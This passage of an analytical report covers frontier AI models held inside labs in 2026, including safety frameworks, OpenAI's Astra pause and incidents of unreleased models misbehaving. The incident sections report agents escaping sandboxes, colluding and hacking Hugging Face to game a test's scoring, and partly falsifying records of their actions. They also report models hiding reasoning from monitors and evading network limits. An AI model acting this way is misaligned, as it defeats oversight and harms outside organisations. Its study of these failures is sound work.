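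The doubling time, D, is also an average over uneven steps. Mythos Preview was a much larger jump from Opus 4.6 than Model 2 was from Mythos 5, so delays of equal length can correspond to quite different amounts of progress. Outsiders also calculate D mostly from models on sale. If the delay before release is the same for every model, the public trend lags the internal one but has the same slope. If the delays are getting longer, the public trend rises more slowly than the internal one, and the formula understates the lead.

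### Do internal models speed up AI research?

A developer whose best model helps to build the next one may pull further ahead of the public, and Anthropic has published more about this than its rivals. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described a way to measure the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Claude led 26 percent of that work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, doing large portions under close direction from staff, but did none of it fully autonomously.

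IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic produced these figures. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then assigned the level of automation. A model may overrate or misjudge the work of its own family, and written records may miss the conversations in which people decide what to try. A moderate improvement in Claude could also have produced the steep rise, if many tasks were already just below the line between collaborating and leading. And Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks but contribute less than a quarter of the progress, if people still make the most important decisions.

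The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude and human researchers each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

A better test is whether models are improving faster than before. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed staff. They found that Anthropic's scores on its capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They judged more broadly that the pace on well-specified tasks had about doubled, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed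 about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that the public had not seen. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The difference between the two estimates is well within METR's margin of error, so by itself it is only slight evidence that outsiders were seeing the trend late.

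METR's finding that progress has sped up is more secure than the explanation for it. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic does not believe that AI assistance produced the jump to Mythos. In informal polls, users of the best internal model told the company that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR reasonably gave these polls very little weight, because staff answered them quickly and a person who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

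Still, METR had seen more than anyone else outside the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged Anthropic's public risk report in August to have understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was making the company's research faster, though he could not give a precise figure. The evidence indicates that AI is speeding up research at one company, probably by a lot, but outsiders cannot yet tell exactly how much.

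### What could widen or narrow the gap

Faster research would widen the capability gap between internal and public models, even though it does not by itself lengthen the wait for release. If Anthropic released every model after the same 15 weeks, its customers would get better models sooner, but each week of waiting would contain more progress. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a 15-week wait holds about as much improvement as 28 weeks used to.

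The wait for public release may also get longer. A company has less reason to sell a model that does research well, since competitors could use it to catch up. Safety work takes longer when a model has more dangerous abilities to test and block. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. The America First Policy Institute believes that restricted release is probably widening the gap too, though it approves of giving defenders and the government early access. One plausible reason is that paying partners reduce the pressure to finish a public version.

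However, competition and the need for revenue push companies to release their models. A model that only staff use brings in no sales, and the advantage of withholding it disappears once a rival sells something similar. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that on 28 May Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would offer Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 twelve days later. A rival's release can also shrink the gap without any decision by the leading company, because the best public model may come from any developer.

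These pressures will probably keep the wait for general ability to a few months, as long as several companies remain closely matched and depend on customers. They are much weaker for a specific ability that a company blocks in its public product, since it can still sell the rest of the model. They hardly apply to a company with nothing on sale. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started, has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute writes that the US government has no visibility into it. Its best model could be well ahead of or well behind the best public models.

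## How does a company decide to hold a capability back?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written policy for deciding when a model needs more safeguards before anyone trains, uses or releases it. These are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026). The companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them. All three rely on capability thresholds, stated levels of ability at which a company promises extra safeguards.

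### From a test result to a signature

A decision starts with evaluation. OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, it sets a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a helpful-only version of the model and give it the best tools available. If OpenAI wants more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by outside experts. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it gets to a dangerous level. Anthropic does not commit to particular tests because it concluded in 2024 that fixed ones could miss new risks or be too cautious.

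Someone then has to decide whether the results meet the threshold, and this is often the hardest step. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but no test determines how many systems count as "many". Anthropic (2026) described a similar problem in biology when it revised its policy in February. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

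Anthropic's threshold for automated research looks more exact but still requires judgment. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if the computing power and efficiency behind new models normally multiply their effective scale by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. The margin of error on METR's October estimate for Anthropic includes values above and below a doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July, Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether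 a model had crossed the threshold. Crossing it makes a model "highly capable", the category to which Anthropic's main promises about competitors apply.

Once a model has crossed a threshold, or might have, staff choose safeguards based on how harm could occur. OpenAI distinguishes malicious users from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. Refusals and identity checks help against malicious users, while misaligned models require monitoring and limits on what they can access. Security controls protect the weights from theft in either case. Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, when a model reaches one of its critical levels. None of the three companies gives a figure for acceptable risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI's version "isn't much of a commitment"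 because it doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation that leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, reasonably calls the governance section thin. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's revenue. Anthropic shows some awareness of this problem in its recommendations for the industry, which include controls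 at the automated research threshold that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around its rules on using the model.

The decision can come up for review later. In its next risk report, Anthropic has to revisit any significant internal deployment that began between reports and discuss whether it still looks reasonable. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were right. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. OpenAI promises to reassess safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing, and Google DeepMind may update its safety cases after incidents.

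### Which thresholds cover internal use?

Google DeepMind's thresholds for misuse cover weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model that reaches one needs safeguards against misuse only before external release. Inside the company, the framework calls for secure weights and otherwise relies on measures such as background checks and access restrictions to stop staff misusing the model. The thresholds for AI research and for a model's ability to evade oversight also cover "high-risk" internal use, but they do not restrict further development. Google DeepMind schedules its full capability assessment before a new model's first external release. It also checks versions during development "as appropriate", but a model it does not plan to release has no fixed date for a full assessment.

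OpenAI defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. At High, most safeguards against misuse must be in place before external release, while security controls apply during development. Only the High threshold for cybersecurity specifically requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. This seems odd, because a model good at AI research is also likely to do most of its work inside the company, yet the High level lists only security controls for that ability. At Critical, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, whether or not it plans to release the model.

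Anthropic wrote its threshold for misaligned systems with internal use in mind. The policy's main near-term example is an AI system that an AI company relies on heavily and that could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind, or from automated research, than the models it has already analysed publicly. This rule does not require the company to stop using the model. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate compliance framework.

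| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that cover internal use | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | High for cybersecurity, if use is large-scale; Critical in every category | Evading oversight; speeding up or automating AI research |
| Main consequence | Public risk analysis | Safeguards against misalignment; at Critical, a halt until standards exist | Review before high-risk internal use |
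| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed governance function |
| Role of the board | Must approve, with the trust, if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | A committee oversees decisions | Not specified |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Some promises to delay depend on it | May lower safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival | May count rivals' public models when judging added risk |

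### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this commitment with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The second covers what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone.

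Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on every developer, so if the careful ones stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful ones also lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that some safeguards are beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND has judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models approached the thresholds, but the US federal government had mostly turned its attention to competitiveness. Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

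Anthropic's general argument for waiting for competitors is stronger for misuse than for accidents inside a company. An attacker who can get the same help from a rival's model loses little when Anthropic withholds its own, but a model that escapes from Anthropic's systems is dangerous whatever OpenAI does. Suppose two companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe through an internal model. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 percent. If one company stopped, the risk would fall by about half, to 2 percent, unless stopping made the other company more reckless or deprived it of safety research it would have used.

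Appendix A of the policy contains the conditional commitments. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

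Suppose that Halden, the invented maker of the waterworks model, adopts the same text and has two rivals a month behind it, one with poor safeguards. The first promise does not apply because Halden has no secure lead, and the second does not apply because one rival cannot make a strong safety argument. Halden is therefore free to continue, as it would be if it could not tell how careful its rivals were, because both promises require strong evidence before they apply. Yet a promise to delay would be most useful in a close race between secretive companies when one of them is careless.

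The problem gets worse if all three companies adopt the text. Each has a reason to stay careful if the others are, but if all three are careless, each can truthfully say that its rivals have not met the condition, and none has to improve. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a related problem, in which slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by not slowing down, whatever the others do. Credible conditional promises would improve on that by making shared restraint stable, but they do not settle who should go first, and they work only if the companies can check one another.

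OpenAI, like Anthropic, links its safeguards to its rivals' behaviour. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Under its framework, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit how far standards can fall, but staying more protective than the least careful developer may not require much care.

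Anthropic's policy has some safeguards against using competitors as an excuse. When a decision to go ahead relies heavily on arguing that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. If Anthropic also considers the industry's overall risk high, it must publish its comparison with competitors. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix does not cover. These measures make it harder for the company to wait quietly for competitors, but they don't require it to stop.

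Anthropic gave up less than the headline change suggests, because it had never properly defined the safeguards for its highest levels, and an unconditional promise to meet an undefined standard was always going to be hard to enforce. But outsiders did lose a simple test of whether the company had kept its word.

### OpenAI and Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical cyber capability, the company's strictest threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

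Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview over such concerns in April, but its own staff kept using the model.

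OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested smaller runs. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to the finding about Astra and partly to a July incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

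The new monitoring used small detectors to check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that nothing was wrong. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company moved safety research into the new environments first, while many other Astra tasks remained paused.

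Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is unclear. At the Critical level, the framework calls for development to halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, yet some Astra training and evaluation continued. OpenAI could reply that it had not confirmed the capability, or that its new controls amounted to the required specification. Both replies are defensible, but in April 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and in August it was still planning that update. Neither of its August announcements invoked the clause about rivals.

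On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, the company planned a broad release soon but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The finding could therefore have delayed the release by four weeks at most, and possibly by much less, since OpenAI might not have been ready to launch in early August.

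A concern about the safeguards remained because Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI's August controls relied partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The monitors also examined its actions and internal activity, but reading the chain of thought is less effective if the model reveals less of its reasoning there.

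The other companies' policies would have treated the same test result differently. Google DeepMind's framework would have required the company to secure the weights of a model with a dangerous cyber capability, but to add safeguards against misuse only before external release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* would have required nothing for the cyber capability itself, although its threshold for misaligned systems might have applied. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that, on the Friday before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had said its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

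OpenAI's decision is evidence against the strongest version of the worry about conditional promises, because the company slowed down while its main rival did not. The evidence is limited, though, since the delay was short and OpenAI had other reasons to act. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. He expected that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign. She argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than setting a fixed delay.

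OpenAI had changed its procedures by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs one safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. This fixes one weakness of rules based on release, because the company has to make a separate decision before its own staff use a model for practical work. OpenAI also said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time. The announcement is vaguer about who decides. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, whereas the 2025 framework tasked that group with judging whether safeguards were sufficient.

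### The staff dispute of November 2026

Six days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute inside both companies. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates told Mills that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. A third option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

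The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models become better at gaming the rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety measures. The most advanced internal models had also shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing a misleading version for their monitors. One researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

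Several employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared that executives would put profit before safety or had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that its responsibility began in training and included its own use of models. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026), neither company had announced an end to public releases. Leaders at both companies shared some of the employees' concern about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the 1,386 people who signed a July letter asking the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of development.

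The report is good evidence of a serious disagreement, since so many people described it. It is much weaker evidence of how many employees held each view, because the sources were anonymous, worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces.

Keeping the models internal would also do little about the main fears the sources described. It would help prevent criminals from misusing a model, but the sources mainly described models that cheat, deceive their monitors and resist containment. Such a model is already inside the company, where it may have access to valuable code and to the systems that train its successor. External release triggers many of the safeguards in the companies' frameworks, so an internal-only policy would leave those safeguards untriggered. Business Today describes a compromise in which outsiders would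 get limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would reduce misuse and bring in some revenue, but the full model would still be running inside the company. Stopping training, as some employees want, would be more consistent with the dangers they describe, but it is also the most costly option and, if only one company does it, the most exposed to competition.

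## What can go wrong while a capability stays inside?

A model can do harm in the outside world even if its developer never releases it. A thief may copy it, an employee or contractor may misuse it, or it may take harmful actions by itself. The few people who control it may use it to gain power over everyone else, and the public and the government may be unprepared for abilities they do not know exist. There is detailed evidence from 2026 of weak controls on contractors and of harmful actions by models. Theft of a leading model's weights and a seizure of power are still forecasts. There is some evidence that outsiders are unprepared, but it is so far small in scale.

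### Theft

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without the company's classifiers, account checks or logs, and can fine-tune away any remaining refusals. Models sold through online access carry the same risk, since their weights are also kept private, but withholding a model makes theft more attractive. A foreign intelligence service can buy access to a public model or train an imitation on its answers, but it has to break in or recruit an insider to get a withheld one.

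None of the incidents described below is known to have involved stolen weights, but they revealed weaknesses that a thief could exploit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 19 July 2026, agents running on the company's own models gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and reached credentials for its cloud services. These agents started inside the network, which an outside thief would first have to enter. Afterwards, OpenAI moved copies of the main model's weights from where researchers had kept them to restricted storage, so the weights had presumably been easier to reach before.

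Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing 'tens of thousands' of security incidents* also lists a headline about security researchers who were paid after using Claude to hack into OpenAI. This is weak evidence that a frontier model could be stolen, because breaking into a company's systems falls far short of taking a model from them. But if RAND is right that nobody can yet meet a security standard meant to stop the most capable states, a company that stores a dangerous model for years is relying on those states not to try hard enough to steal it.

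### Misuse by staff and contractors

Insiders often have access to a form of a model that no customer gets, because testing and training require it. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that it had given this access to far more people than it had realised.

Anthropic put its classifiers against biological weapons into service in May 2025. Until April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many inadequately. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. A single setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging,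 which helps to explain why the gap lasted eleven months.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers try to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

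That conclusion is reasonable but depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous requests, because reading flagged transcripts catches false alarms but not conversations that the model wrongly passed. More troubling, Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February risk report. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low, and it now thinks other such gaps are more likely. thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing problems it did not have to. No rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which may mean that rivals have no such gaps or that they have not looked for them.

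The published cases concern contractors, including a few who used Mythos Preview without permission. Employees usually have wider access, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls being built to stop them from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An employee who means harm would presumably look for a way around these controls.

### The Hugging Face breach

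Harmful action by the models themselves is now the best-documented of the five dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents got out of the sandboxes and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face.

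METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Among its 898 tasks there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of them impossible, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from this group. Many agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. But their messages show that they expected a stricter check, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked.

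| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents on a shared OpenAI service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using these messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to similar activity; the on-call team lets the test continue |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
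| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

OpenAI's security alert came eight days after the break-in began and almost eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents misbehaving in this way. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI made the connection, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

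OpenAI did not monitor the models' written reasoning during these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after improving its methods with knowledge of what to look for. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because people had noticed warning signs in May and June but did not grasp their importance. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the messages between agents.

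OpenAI had also protected its customers' version better than its internal one. In later tests, ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Measuring a model's maximum ability is a good reason to remove filters, but not to leave the model unmonitored.

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. This was in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, and it is training models to stop and report a broken task. New rules are meant to make clear who may halt a run and who may approve restarting it.

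Stix and colleagues warned in 2025 of a more serious possibility, that an internal model might secretly and strategically pursue its own goals while helping to build its successors. The July agents are weak evidence for this, because they were trying to pass a test and some refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. But the agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. A model can evidently attack a third party and make the evidence less reliable without having a long-term plan against its developer.

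Problems have also appeared outside tests. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, after failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI restored some access after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

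Similar failures also occurred outside OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests, and Axios reports that most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, citing the uncertainty created by such incidents.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, that count includes failed attempts, and some of the tests resembled deliberate efforts to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents had not caused real-world harm. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, which is a firmer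 measure.

### The September escape and the second pause

On 20 September, another unreleased OpenAI model got around its network restrictions. The model, an agent still in training, was supposed to search an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since announcing tighter security in August.

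OpenAI detected this incident much faster than the one in July. Its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert. OpenAI's safety case, quoted by Rediff, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The monitors did notice, but OpenAI had no working plan for responding.

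OpenAI called the episode much less severe than some earlier ones, which seems fair, since the agent only sent questions to a chatbot. The company still paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and abandoned training of the model involved. The escape happened even though the training rewards already penalised this behaviour correctly, which suggests that rewards alone are not enough to prevent it.

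The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet while hiding its activity from the company's monitors. The exercise also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers then released corrected versions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a separate review but had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

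Short pauses can therefore achieve something concrete. The two-week pause that began in late July, however, did not prevent the September escape.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without any internet access until its safeguards improved. This makes it harder to teach models to browse and use online services. But it addresses the cause of both incidents more directly than better monitoring does, since an agent with no route out cannot attack a stranger's server even if nobody is watching. Customers and staff still want agents that work online. Unless OpenAI keeps a model trained this way offline permanently, the model will first use the live internet later, when people are starting to rely on it.

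### Power in few hands

Stix and colleagues also describe how a withheld capability could concentrate power. A company builds AI that can do the work of AI researchers, who are among the scarcest and most valuable workers it has. It then gains more by using this AI to build a better one than by selling it to competitors. Each round increases its lead, and because the work happens internally, nobody outside notices how far ahead it is. Whoever controls the AI could eventually use that advantage to disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly.

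This is a forecast, and the evidence supports only its early steps. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, and companies use models they have no plan to sell. It is much less certain that a lead would keep growing, because a company that stopped selling its best models would need another source of money for chips, perhaps investors or a government that expected a share of the advantage.

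The company would also have to turn its technical lead into influence over the outside world. It could do so by trading, persuading people or breaking into computers. All of these leave traces, but the traces do not always identify the culprit quickly. The July attack left thousands, yet it took until 20 July to establish whose agents were responsible.

People inside the company are another check. A small group that wants to abuse its power usually needs many helpers, any of whom may refuse or talk to a reporter, as more than two dozen people did in the November 2026 dispute. AI that does the helpers' work would weaken this check, especially if the group's leaders could decide which requests the AI refuses. This seems a better reason for concern than the size of a company's technical lead, because it could apply even when the lead is small.

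Releasing the model would spread its abilities more widely, but a company also has a lot of power if everyone depends on its model, and it can still keep the most useful version for itself.

### An unprepared public and government

People prepare for a new capability partly by encountering it. OpenAI learned how customers would misuse GPT-3 only after it had customers, and defenders who have never seen a model's abilities have to guess what to defend against. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when it had to deal with hundreds of agents running largely on a model that the public did not know about. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, afterwards praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Hugging Face benefits from openness because it hosts openly available models, but it had also just suffered from another company's secrecy.

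OpenAI's agents also got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and OpenAI took 84 days to inform the agency. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company also kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a German wiki to exchange messages. Sam Altman said OpenAI was working through an enormous volume of logs, and that businesses whose flaws its agents had found should decide whether to disclose those flaws. These are good reasons to delay publication, since announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but poor reasons to delay a private warning to the affected organisation.

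Disclosure led to action in at least one case. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic revealed that Claude had taken unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites.

The larger fear is that an ability far beyond anything publicly available will arrive before people have time to adjust. Nothing on that scale has happened, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that democratic control of AI requires the public to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the companies, not just what risks and incidents they report. A company could provide much of that understanding without giving anyone access to the model.

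### What withholding prevents

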